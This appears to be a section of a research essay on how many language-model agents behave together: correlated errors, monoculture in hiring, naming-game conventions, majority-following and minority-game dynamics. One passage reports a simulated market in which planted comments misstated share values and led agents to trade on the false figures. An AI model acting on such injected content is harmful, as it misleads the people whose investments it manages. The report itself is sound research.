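*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios, more capable pairs also had a higher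 correlation, but having the same provider made no significant difference.

Several studies from 2026 report correlations that we can put directly into the formula. Guneet Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how the sentences in each of 1,000 pairs were logically related, and counted a judgment as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers 15 small models that made rough numerical estimates. Begin and colleagues tested four small models on questions about common misconceptions.

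| Agents | Correlation of errors (r) | Ceiling on effective number (1/r) |
|---|---|---|
| One small model, repeated estimates (*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*) | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Different small models, same estimates | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Three chatbots, forecasts (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| People, forecasts (typical range cited there) | 0.1–0.3 | 3.3–10 |
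| Copies of one small model, misconceptions (Begin and colleagues) | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| Different small models, misconceptions | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| Nine judges from seven families (Guneet Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.6 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because some studies score answers as right or wrong and others measure how far off they are. Still, every AI population in the table has a ceiling below three. Begin and colleagues also varied the number of agents in a simulated prediction market. With 5, 10, 20 or 40 copies of the same model, the effective number stayed between 1.4 and 1.5, and the market was never more accurate than a single agent alone.

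People aren't independent either. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same kinds of task, about twice as many as the nine models. The difficulty of the questions explains little of why the models fail together. It accounted for about 7 per cent of the gap between the model panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, or 14 per cent with a finer measure of difficulty.

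The average correlation r can also understate how often all the agents are wrong together, even when it describes ordinary variation well, and this matters for tail events. For example, three agents might each be wrong half the time. If on every question either exactly one of them is wrong or all three are, with all four possibilities equally likely, then every pair has a correlation of zero. Yet all three are wrong together a quarter of the time, twice as often as independent agents would be. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a gap of about this size among 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent, while a calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 per cent. A few of the 17 may have a wrong official answer, which would make every good model fail at once,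 but the three-agent example doesn't depend on them.

### Kleinberg and Raghavan on monoculture

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can do harm even without a shock. The usual worry is that a shock will hit everyone at once, as a single disease can destroy a field of identical crops.

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the top remaining candidate in its ranking. A firm can use its own human assessor, who makes independent mistakes, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm is better off using, whatever the other firm does. Yet when both firms use this algorithm,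 together they hire worse people than if both had used their assessors.

The proof needs two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, either ranking's top candidate must be better on average than its runner-up. The firm that chooses second then has a reason to want its own independent ranking, because with a shared one it always gets the runner-up. The proof also requires that this firm do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking, since a less accurate rival is more likely to leave a good candidate available.

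The theorem shows that a shared algorithm can do harm, not that all of them do. A perfect one would lead the firms to hire the two best candidates. Kim and colleagues tested the idea by simulating a job market with real CVs and 20 language models. Firms made their worst hires when they all used the same randomly chosen model, and their best when each used a recent model from a different company. Those recent models were more correlated with one another than a random selection, so their accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the total loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

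These results concern the quality of decisions, but shared models can also make each applicant's outcome harder to predict. Suppose 20 firms each interview a quarter of the applicants. If the firms choose independently and at random, an applicant can expect about five interviews, and only 0.3 per cent get none. If all the firms use one ranking, a quarter of the applicants get 20 interviews and the rest get none. The total number of interviews is the same, but each applicant's prospects depend on a single judgement. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview even when 20 firms used 20 different models, although some of them may not have suited any of the jobs.

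### From correlation to unpredictability

A low effective number means agents move together, which can make them easier to forecast. Suppose 100,000 agents with the same model and the same instructions manage people's savings, and a company issues an ambiguous profit warning. Anyone who shows the warning to one copy learns what nearly all of them will do, provided the copies don't react to each other. Learning as much about 100,000 different people would require a survey.

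But the forecaster needs the warning first. Before it arrives, someone forecasting the human investors can rely on experience, which might show that about 30 per cent sell after a typical warning, with little variation. The identical agents, however, might all sell after one warning and all hold after the next. Their average behaviour over many warnings could match people's exactly and still be a poor guide to what they will do after any particular warning.

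The estimation study shows how much these two kinds of predictability can differ. For a given question, one estimate's deviation from the model's average answer was almost uncorrelated with another's (between −0.01 and 0.03), so averaging 30 estimates removed nearly all the random variation. It did not remove the error that all 30 had in common. Anyone who repeated the exercise would get almost the same average, wrong by almost the same amount. The correlation is therefore close to zero across repeated runs of one question, where the insurer's reasoning works almost perfectly, and about 0.9 across different questions, where it barely works at all.

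Whether a common response does harm depends on what the agents have in common. Ross and colleagues simulated a market with varying proportions of language-model agents and traders who bought and sold at random. When the agents had accurate information about what a share was worth, the price stayed closer to its true value as agents made up more of the market. The researchers then gave every agent eight comments per round claiming that this information overstated the value by 25 to 30 per cent. With these comments, pricing got worse with each additional agent, and when no random traders were left, the average pricing error was five to seven times that of a market with only random traders. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower figure, so part of this result comes from the agents following instructions. Someone who knew about the comments could have predicted the direction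 of the error, but the agents' record of pricing shares well would have been badly misleading on its own.

When agents share a model, the advantage in prediction therefore shifts towards whoever can test that model in the current situation. The provider can do this at any time. Anyone who subscribes to the same model can also do it to some extent, but without other people's private instructions. Outsiders who rely on past behaviour are worse off, particularly because a new version of the model can change all the agents' responses overnight.

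### Whether personal instructions and private data restore independence

People's agents do not all have the same instructions, and many have access to their user's messages, purchases or accounts. Rewording the instructions seems to do little by itself to make agents more independent. Guneet Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to between 2.15 and 2.18 independent votes whether Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the options or made the answers more random. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered this to 1.94. Begin and colleagues had more success giving ten agents distinct roles, such as sceptic and subject expert, which cut the correlation between them from 0.60 to 0.44, but the ten were still equivalent to only about two independent agents.

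Personal information has a larger effect on what agents choose. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, asked 348 people to pick films, books and podcasts, and had agents pick for them from the same lists. Agents given no information about a person chose items far more popular than the person's own picks. Agents given a summary of the person's ChatGPT history chose items less popular than the person's own picks, though the selection for each person became narrower on one of two measures. If that holds elsewhere, personal agents may keep people different from each other while making each person easier to predict.

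But lasting differences in taste don't make agents independent. Two investment agents can hold quite different portfolios, one cautious and one bold, and still both sell a tenth of their shares after the same news. The correlation between them depends on how they interpret the news, so personal data reduce the correlation only if they change that interpretation.

Saurabh Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, calculates how much they would have to. In this model of investment advice, the average correlation between clients' agents is

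r = (1 − h)[c + (1 − c)H],

where h is the share of the variation in agents' views that comes from each client's own circumstances, c is the correlation between different providers' models, and H is the chance that two clients have the same provider. One chatbot had about 80 per cent of worldwide use in September 2026, which makes H about 0.66. With c at 0.48 and h at 0.4, any number of clients are worth about 2.0 independent investors. Spreading them evenly over a great many providers would raise this only to 3.5. Doubling the personal share to 0.8 would raise it to about 6, and reaching 100 would take a personal share of nearly 99 per cent.

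Even these figures assume that clients' circumstances are independent. An agent may keep its client's large mortgage private, but a rise in interest rates will affect that client and everyone else with a large mortgage on the same day.

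## Agreement in groups of language models of different sizes

The variance formula treats the correlation between agents as given. But interaction can make agents more alike, even if they choose independently at first, and the size of this effect may depend on the number of agents. Flint and colleagues' experiments with groups of different sizes provide the most direct evidence on this.

### The naming game

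Those experiments use the naming game, in which a population has to settle on a word without anyone in charge. The word stands for any convention, which is a choice among equally workable options, like driving on the left. The two-word version for language models works as follows.

1. A program picks two agents at random from a population of N.
2. Each agent chooses one of the two words without seeing the other's choice.
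3. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Each agent then sees what the other chose, and the encounter goes into its memory, which holds only the last five.
5. The program picks another pair. N encounters make up one round.

An agent's memory is only a few lines of text in its prompt, which also includes the scoring rules and a request for the next choice. The prompt describes a game between two players and doesn't mention that the partner keeps changing. Agents earn no points for agreement across the whole population. Any such agreement arises because an agent scores better with a word that its next partner is also likely to choose.

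Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had 24 copies of the same model play with ten letters instead of the two words. Populations of each of the four models they tried settled on a single letter, within 15 rounds for all but the oldest model. Populations of 200 agents agreed about as quickly.

Some letters won much more often than others, although all ten were equally good. Sometimes the preferences of individual agents explain such a pattern. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, populations always settled on A, which single agents also overwhelmingly chose. But with the ten letters, populations of two of the models favoured particular letters even though single agents showed no significant preference when choosing alone. Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias.

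They traced its origin in a game with only the letters Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is statistically no different from a coin toss. It chose M 48.7 per cent of the time in its second encounter and 56.3 per cent in its third. The imbalance came from how the agent responded to certain histories. If it had failed twice, first by choosing M when its partner chose Q and then by choosing Q when its partner chose M, it chose M 85 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped in that history, an even-handed agent would choose Q 85 per cent of the time, but this one did so only 45 per cent of the time. From then on, agents met M more often in successful encounters, which made them more likely to choose it again.

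A few stubborn agents can overturn a settled convention. Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with one letter and then introduced agents that always chose the other one. Once there were enough stubborn agents, the whole population switched. Experiments with people have put the threshold at about 25 per cent of the group. With language models it ranged from 2 per cent, or one agent in a population of 48, to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the population was already using. Llama 3.1 populations that had settled on the weaker letter switched to the stronger one without any stubborn agents. A convention's long stability is therefore poor evidence of how much it would take to overturn it.

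Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may merely be reproducing a known result they read about in training. When they showed a model the prompt, it recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating whatever had worked. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that every model they asked took the game to involve only two players. They added that if agents always stuck to the first word that worked, the population would stay divided, because different pairs succeed with different words. The objection has some force against the claim that agreement arises spontaneously. It matters less for prediction, because even a model that learned in training that such games end in agreement is unlikely to have learned that 24 copies of itself will agree on M.

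### From two agents to ten thousand

The same three researchers, joined by Romualdo Pastor-Satorras, then varied the number of agents in the study by Flint and colleagues (Ashery published it under the name Flint). Calling a language model for every choice would cost too much with thousands of agents, so they replaced the model with a table of its behaviour. With two words, each encounter has four possible outcomes, so a memory of up to five encounters can take only 1,365 forms: one empty, four with a single encounter, sixteen with two, and so on up to 1,024 with five. For each form, they recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the two words. A simulated agent looks up its current memory in the table and chooses a word at random using those probabilities.

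The shortcut seems to be sound. For 64 possible memories, Flint and colleagues compared the table for Microsoft's Phi-4 with 1,000 answers the model had written. Four of the 64 differed significantly at the 5 per cent level, when chance alone would produce about three. In three further comparisons, simulated populations of various sizes behaved much like populations of agents that called the model each time.

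The study covers four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B) and eleven pairs of words with social connotations, such as "her" and "his". In populations of 24 agents, interaction amplified some of the preferences that single agents had, turning a slight leaning towards "Mexican" over "American" into a strong one. It also created preferences that single agents did not have, such as "African" over "White", and reversed others. For example, single agents leaned towards "straight", but their populations mostly settled on "gay". Flint and colleagues call all three effects collective misalignment, meaning a mismatch between the group and its members, not a conflict with human values.

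In the standard theoretical version of the naming game, each agent has a fixed bias and the population only amplifies it, so a forecaster would have expected every large population to choose whatever a single agent prefers. The forecaster also could not have used one model's result to predict another's. Single agents of all four models treated "her" and "his" almost alike, yet populations of QwQ and Phi-4 tended to settle on "her" and populations of GPT-4o and Llama on "his".

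The winner became more certain as populations grew, and the figures for GPT-4o with "White" and "African" are typical. The entropy column shows the uncertainty about which of the two words would win.

| Agents (N) | Probability that "African" wins | Entropy across runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.599 | 0.97 bits |
| 10 | 0.720 | 0.86 bits |
| 100 | 0.981 | 0.14 bits |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | about 0 |

A critical size is the population size at which collective behaviour changes in kind. Here it is the size beyond which every run that ends in agreement ends on the same word. It was two for Llama with the words "short" and "tall", and around 10,000 for QwQ with "Black" and "White". According to City St George's, there is "no single number at which the change happens". A tester therefore can't assume either that a population of 500 will behave like one of 50,000 or that it will behave differently.

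Large Llama populations kept using both words when the choice was between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more", and agreement was rarer in larger populations. A few small QwQ populations also failed to agree on "husband" or "wife", but large ones always agreed.

The pattern held when the researchers changed the rewards, the length of memory and the randomness of the models' answers. Collective bias also appeared, and grew with population size, in a variant where agents gave a short reason with each choice. The extra computation limited the population sizes the researchers could test in this variant, and they have not yet established whether reversals also occur in it.

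### Why large populations repeat themselves

A mean-field model describes a very large population by the share of agents in each state and ignores chance fluctuations. In this case an agent's state is its memory, and the equation is

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j).

Here xₖ is the share of agents with memory k. Agents leave state k through encounters, which gives the term −xₖ. An agent whose memory stays the same counts as leaving and re-entering. Agents enter state k when an agent with memory i meets one with memory j and ends up with memory k. The meeting has probability xᵢxⱼ, and the agent then ends up with memory k with probability Pₖ(i, j), whose values all come from the table of the model's behaviour. The equation contains neither N nor any random term, so the starting mix of memories fully determines how the shares change.

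A population stops changing when every agent's memory contains only the same word. There are two such states, one for each word. A state is stable if a few agents that deviate soon return to the shared word, and unstable if they draw others away from it. With GPT-4o and Phi-4, both states were stable for all eleven pairs of words, so the equation allows agreement on either word.

The word a population agrees on depends on where the population starts, just as the valley a ball rolls into depends on which side of the ridge it starts on. The starting points that lead to a given word are that word's basin of attraction. All agents begin with empty memories, so a very large population always starts from the same point and agrees on the same word.

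Small populations start there too, but chance can push them toward the other outcome. If ten agents each choose between two words at random, the standard deviation of the share that picks a given word is 16 percentage points. With 10,000 agents it is half a point. As in the insurer's case, averaging makes a large population's early course almost the same in every run, and interaction between the agents then turns that course into unanimity.

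The equation also explains why some populations never agreed. For Llama with "less" and "more", both states are unstable, so any agreement would not last. With "old" and "young", one state is unstable and the other is on the borderline of stability.

The spread falls only if every run starts the same way. If ten thousand agents come from a platform where the weaker word was already usual, and agreement on that word is stable, they may keep it as reliably as agents with empty memories would have chosen the other. Someone who knows the model and the size of the population but not its history could then forecast the wrong word with complete confidence.

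### What tests of one agent can forecast

Llama's choice between "straight" and "gay" is the clearest case where testing single agents gives the wrong forecast, even though large populations all reach the same result. A single agent prefers "straight", and this preference reverses only in groups of six or more. Testing groups of four would therefore also give the wrong forecast, and the forecast would get worse as the population grew. With "White" and "African", testing one GPT-4o agent suggests that either word is about equally likely to win, but the result among a thousand agents is practically certain.

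As with the ten savers and their bank, the group's result is hard to predict partly because of how the agents are tested. The researchers based their simulations and equation entirely on the answers of a single copy of each model, but they asked about 1,365 different histories instead of just the empty one, and they knew how the program pairs the agents. The premise that nobody can predict the joint result from tests of single agents is therefore too strong, at least for this game, although it holds for tests of an agent that has not met anyone yet.

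The full test is feasible only because the game is so small. With ten words instead of two, each encounter could go a hundred ways, and a memory of five encounters could take about ten billion forms. Agents that bargain in ordinary sentences have too many possible histories for anyone to test them all. A tester would have to sample the histories and might miss the ones that matter, like the double failure that shifted Llama towards M.

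### When every agent sees the whole group

A second line of experiments seems to reach the opposite conclusion about size. In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, first posted in 2024, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) also gave agents a choice between two equally good options, but these agents had no memory and received no rewards. At each step, the program picked one agent, showed it a list of all the others with their current opinions, and asked which opinion it would support. The opinions were meaningless letters, and half of the agents started with each. The researchers kept swapping the letters at random to cancel any bias toward either one. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

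With 50 agents, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached unanimity in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. A population of 150 Llama 3 agents could not agree either. When the researchers split it by opinion and let each group try again, the groups kept dividing until they were small enough to agree.

For nearly every model, one formula describes how an agent responds to the list. Let m be the lead of the first option, meaning the share of agents that support it minus the share that support the other. The probability that an agent chooses the first option is then

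P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)],

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The number β is the majority force. If 60 per cent of the others support an option, m is 0.2, and an agent chooses that option 50 per cent of the time when β is 0, 60 per cent when β is 1, and 77 per cent when β is 3. Physicists use the same formula for the Curie–Weiss model, a mean-field model of a magnet in which every atom tends to line up with the average of all the others.

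The theory of magnets gives two thresholds for β. When β is below 1, no lasting majority forms. When β is above about ½ ln N, the population becomes unanimous in a time that grows only with the logarithm of N. Between these thresholds, a lasting majority forms, but the population becomes unanimous only through a rare coincidence, and the average time this takes grows exponentially with N.

For most models, the majority force weakened as the list got longer, while the force needed for unanimity increased. The two meet at a critical size of about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the majority force was still stronger than unanimity required at 1,000 agents, the largest number tested. Critical size rose roughly exponentially with a model's score on a general-knowledge test. De Marzo and colleagues compare these figures with Dunbar's number,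 an estimate that people can maintain about 200 relationships, although maintaining a relationship is a different task from choosing a letter from a list.

The test for agreement is strict unanimity, so a population can fail it with hardly any disagreement. For example, a population of 1,000 would need a β of 3.5 to pass, but under the formula about 98 per cent of its agents would be on the same side even with a β of 2.

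A population that can't agree can still be easy to predict, because it hovers around an even split when β is below 1. In the magnet model, with β at 0.5 and 1,000 agents, the share that supports each option has a standard deviation of only about two percentage points, and this shrinks as agents join. The outcome is uncertain in the populations that do agree. De Marzo and colleagues started them evenly divided and cancelled any preference between the letters, so either letter was equally likely to win, which is a full bit of entropy at any size.

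### Why the two results differ

The main reason is how much of the population each agent sees in its prompt. In the naming game, agents meet one partner at a time, and the prompt contains at most five encounters whether there are ten agents or ten thousand. Each agent therefore follows the same rule at every size, and adding agents only reduces noise. In De Marzo's experiments, the prompt grows with the population. An agent among 1,000 sees a list of 999 opinions and responds differently than it would to a list of nine. Adding agents therefore changes the rule they follow, and averaging can't correct for that.

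It is not obvious why a longer list makes the models less likely to follow the majority. De Marzo and colleagues checked whether the models lose count, and found no major difference in their performance on counting tasks between short and long lists.

Other differences between the experiments might also contribute. Agents in the naming game earn points for matching, and De Marzo told Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, that goals or rewards would probably make coordination easier. The naming game also leaves in place the models' uneven treatment of the two words, which lets one word win every time. Isolating the effect of information would require adding a running total of everyone's choices to the naming game's prompt and changing nothing else.

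De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of real opinions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels". In the three models they tested at several group sizes, including GPT-5 mini, the majority force held steady or rose slightly between 20 and 500 agents. The weakening of the force in larger groups may therefore be a trait of older models. Even a constant force would eventually be too weak, because the threshold of ½ ln N rises with the number of agents, N. But the threshold rises slowly, and a force of 4 would be enough for about 3,000 agents.

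This time the researchers left the models' preferences in place and accounted for them by adding a bias h to the formula, which becomes P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]. An agent with an h of 0.2 is equally likely to choose either view when 60 per cent of the others hold the one it likes less. If β is large and h is small, a population can get stuck with the view its members like less because most of them held it at the start. This can happen when h is below about 0.27 for a β of 2, or below about 0.43 for a β of 3.

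The outcome then depends heavily on how many agents start with each option. In one example, 50 copies of Google's Gemma 3 chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". When they started evenly split, they always moved towards self-identification. When 35 started with biological sex classification, some runs went one way and some the other, and when 45 did, virtually all ended with biological sex classification. Given "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", Gemma populations chose renewable energy whatever the starting split. Gemma populations could get stuck on more than 60 per cent of the pairs, compared with about 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. Rewording the prompt could change whether populations could get stuck on a given pair.

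Temporary pressure can have the same effect as an uneven start. When the researchers added 35 stubborn agents to the 50 agents in the gender example and later removed them, the population kept the view the stubborn agents had imposed. In the energy example, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

In the tests at several sizes, the bias h tended to shrink as the population grew. The outcome in a larger population therefore depends less on the model's bias and more on the starting majority. This is one way adding agents can make an outcome harder to forecast, at least for someone who knows the model well but not the population's starting opinions. The added difficulty would be much smaller for someone who can see those opinions, such as a platform operator.

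### Identical agents and toy tasks

Each of these populations consists of copies of one model with the same instructions. The published results don't show whether "her" or "his" would win a naming game if half the agents ran on GPT-4o and half on QwQ, or whether the outcome would still become more certain as the group grew. Agents acting for different people would also have different instructions and interests. Flint and colleagues suggest studying mixed populations next, along with networks in which agents meet only some of the others. On a real discussion platform, an agent might see a few individual replies and a count of likes, which falls between the two experimental designs.

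The tasks are also very simple. Agents choose between two options, neither of which is correct, and in the naming game both partners always want to match. De Marzo warned that following the majority is a basic ingredient of coordination, and that tests of it don't measure how agents divide up work or reason about what others intend. An agent trying to get a lower price than its counterpart has no reason to match it, so we can't infer from results about conventions how large populations of such agents would behave.

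The models in the naming-game studies, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are also out of date. The general pattern of the results may well carry over to current models, since four quite different models produced it, but the particular numbers probably won't. Critical sizes differed by a factor of thousands between models and pairs of words, and the majority force behaved differently in models only a year or two newer. Anyone who needs the critical size for a current model would have to measure it again.

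## Rivalry and learning among many agents

In the naming game, an agent does best by doing what the others do. But in many everyday tasks, such as finding a quiet restaurant, an unoccupied charging point or a share that other investors have overlooked, an agent benefits from choosing differently from most others. The strongest theoretical support for the idea that more agents make outcomes harder to predict comes from models of this kind of rivalry and models of players who keep learning from one another.

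### The El Farol bar problem

Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, imagined 100 people who decide every week whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. The evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 go. They decide without talking to each other, and they know only how many people came in earlier weeks.

Any forecast they all share turns out wrong. If everyone expects 40 people, all 100 go, and if everyone expects 80, nobody does. They could avoid this by choosing at random. If each person went with a probability of just under 60 per cent, attendance would average about 60, with a standard deviation of about 5. But Arthur wanted to know what happens when people reason from past attendance, as they usually do.

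He wrote several dozen simple forecasting rules and gave each simulated person a random handful. Everyone acted on whichever of their rules had been most accurate so far. Suppose the last five attendances were 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35. Someone whose best rule is "the same as last week" expects 35 people and goes, while someone whose best rule is "the same as five weeks ago" expects 76 and stays home.

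Attendance fluctuated irregularly from week to week, but its average always settled at 60. About 40 per cent of the rules in use forecast more than 60 people and about 60 per cent forecast fewer, although the rules in each group kept changing. Regular cycles soon vanished because people whose rules detected a cycle acted on it and broke it.

Challet, Marsili and Ottino (2004) showed in *Shedding light on El Farol* that the steady average follows from the law of large numbers and that even agents with no intelligence produce it. The size of the swings around the average is harder to explain, and they found that the swings can be larger than if everyone chose at random.

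Arthur's result also depends on people having different rules. He left readers to work out what would happen if everyone had the same set. Each week, everyone would follow the same best rule, so attendance would always be either 0 or 100.

### The minority game

In 1997 the physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang turned the bar problem into a simpler model, the minority game. An odd number of players, N, each choose one of two sides at the same time, and those on the less crowded side win a point. Everyone then learns which side won, and they play again.

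Players remember only the last m winning sides, so they can distinguish 2^m histories. With m = 3 there are eight, from 000 to 111. A strategy is a table that lists which side to choose after each history. In the standard version, each player gets two random strategies at the start and always uses the one that would have won more often so far.

Savit, Manuca and Riolo, in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, simulated this game with between 11 and 1,001 players. They found that the size of the swings, relative to what coin-flipping players would produce, depends almost entirely on the ratio 2^m/N. When the ratio is large, the players do about as well as coin-flippers. As it falls, they coordinate better and the sides become more evenly split, until the ratio drops below a critical value and coordination breaks down. Savit and colleagues put this value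 near 0.5, and physicists later calculated about 0.34 for very large games.

With m = 5 there are 32 histories, so a ratio of 0.34 corresponds to about 94 players. Up to about that number, adding players makes the swings smaller relative to those of coin-flippers. The last five results also give some indication of which side will win next, and some players win more than half the time. With more players than that, each side wins half the time after every history of five results, and nobody can beat chance. With 101 players, just past the threshold, Savit and colleagues found that the useful patterns had gone but the swings were still smaller than with coin-flipping. In much larger games, the swings are far bigger than with coin-flipping.

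The crowding arises because players learn the same lesson at the same time. For example, when the history 01011 first appears in a game with 1,001 players, their tables prescribe more or less random choices, so the split is even to within about 16 players. If side 1 wins, every strategy that prescribes side 1 for 01011 gains a point, and players favour those strategies the next time this history appears. Only players whose two strategies both prescribe side 0, about a quarter of the population, still choose it, so roughly 750 players crowd onto side 1 and lose. The strategies that prescribe side 0 then gain a point as well, which restores the balance, and the split at the third appearance is close to even again.

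Well past the threshold, the swings therefore grow in proportion to N instead of √N. A game with ten times as many players has swings ten times as large, so the share of players on each side becomes no steadier, whereas an insurer's forecasts improve as it adds policies. The typical size of the swings also varies a good deal between games that differ only in which strategies the players received, so knowing N and m isn't enough to forecast it precisely.

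An observer with a longer memory can still find patterns. Savit and colleagues ran a game with 101 players who each remembered the last four results (m = 4). After any four results, each side was equally likely to win, so the players had no pattern to exploit. But after some sequences of five results, one side won more often than the other, so someone who remembered one more round than the players could beat chance. Someone who also counted how often each history had come up could presumably predict the 75 per cent crowds.

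The minority game gives some, but limited, support to the idea that more agents make outcomes less predictable. Adding players makes the outcome unpredictable to the players themselves, but only once their number passes a critical size that depends on how many past rounds they remember. This size doubles with each extra round of memory and is about 3,000 players for a memory of ten rounds (m = 10). The theory also assumes that players receive their strategies independently and at random, which poorly describes AI agents that share a model.

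### Learning in games with many players

Players in the minority game only switch between two fixed tables. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) studied players who can gradually shift towards any of many actions. Mathematical results like theirs underlie the statement by Hammond and colleagues that chaos can become the norm as agents multiply.

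In this model, p players repeat the same game. Random numbers determine at the start what each player earns for every possible combination of everyone's actions, and these payoffs never change. After each round, a player updates a score for each of its actions:

Qᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − α)Qᵢ(t) + uᵢ(t).

Here Qᵢ is the score of action i, and uᵢ(t) is the average payoff that action would have earned against the others' current behaviour, whether or not the player chose it. The number α is the memory loss. If α is 0.1, a payoff from ten rounds ago counts about a third as much as the latest one.

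The player then chooses action i with probability

xᵢ = exp(βQᵢ) / Σₖ exp(βQₖ),

where β is the intensity of choice. A player with a β of 0 ignores the scores and chooses at random. If there are two actions and their scores differ by 1, the player picks the better one 62 per cent of the time when β is 0.5 and 88 per cent when β is 2.

When players learn slowly, only the ratio α/β matters. If one action always earns one unit more than another, its score builds up a lead of 1/α, and players' choices depend on that lead multiplied by β. A high α/β therefore means that players forget quickly or respond weakly to what they remember.

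The remaining parameter is the payoff correlation, Γ. When Γ is −1, the players' payoffs sum to zero for every outcome, so one player can gain only if others lose. When Γ is 0, the payoffs are unrelated. When Γ is at its maximum, p − 1, all players always earn the same payoff.

If α/β is high enough, the players settle on the same probabilities wherever they start. This is a unique fixed point, and for prediction it is the ideal case, because a forecaster doesn't need to know the players' history. Sanders and colleagues calculated how high α/β has to be when there are very many possible actions. For unrelated payoffs, the boundary is

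α/β = √(e(p − 1)),

where e is about 2.718. This gives roughly 1.6 for two players, 5 for ten, 16 for 100 and 52 for 1,000. Players with an α/β of 10 would settle in a game of 37 but not in a game of 38. For any fixed α/β there is such a limit, and in this sense the region of guaranteed convergence shrinks towards nothing as p grows.

Outside that region, the outcome depends on the players' interests. When interests are opposed (Γ below 0), the usual result is chaos, with regular cycles near the boundaries. In one three-player example, the probability that a player would use a given action varied over time by a factor of up to 10^20. When interests are shared (Γ above 0), the players' strategies eventually stop changing, but they can settle at many different points, depending on where they start.

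Chaos limits how far ahead a forecaster can predict, however long they have watched the game. When a game instead has many resting points, the hard part is knowing the starting position, and once the players have settled, their behaviour is perfectly predictable. The chaotic games still alternated between calm and turbulent periods, as financial markets do, so an observer in a calm period could reasonably expect the calm to last a while.

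The evidence is much stronger for some of these results than for others. A payoff table for ten players with ten actions each contains 100 billion numbers, so Sanders and colleagues could simulate games of at most five players, and the five-player games had only four actions per player. The results for large numbers of players come from a calculation that assumes an unlimited number of actions. It agreed well with simulations of two players with 50 actions each, but only roughly with the five-player games. The calculation fails when players share interests, so the finding that more players mean a larger region with many resting points comes from simulations alone in that case.

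Chaos can also arise with only two players. Galla and Farmer (2013) found it in two-player games with many actions, mainly when the players had opposed interests and long memories. In *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017) found it even when each player had only two actions, in games like matching pennies, if the players adjusted quickly. But the chaos in these two-action games is close to a regular cycle, and they note that a player might guess the pattern and exploit it. With more players, the chaos tends to involve more independent movements at once, which makes the pattern harder to guess.

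### May's condition

The ecologist Robert May had found a similar limit in 1972. Many biologists thought that ecosystems with more species were more stable. May considered S species that would each return to their normal numbers if left alone after a disturbance. Any species affects any other with probability C, called the connectance, and the effects are random, as often helpful as harmful. If s is the typical strength of an effect, relative to the speed at which a species recovers alone, a large system is almost certainly stable when

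s√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable when s√(SC) is above 1.

Suppose s is 0.2 and each species affects a tenth of the others. With 100 species, the left-hand side is 0.2 × √10, or 0.63, and the system recovers from small disturbances. The limit is 250 species. With 400, the value is 1.26, and some small disturbances grow. The system might then move to a different resting point, start to cycle or become chaotic, and May's condition doesn't determine which.

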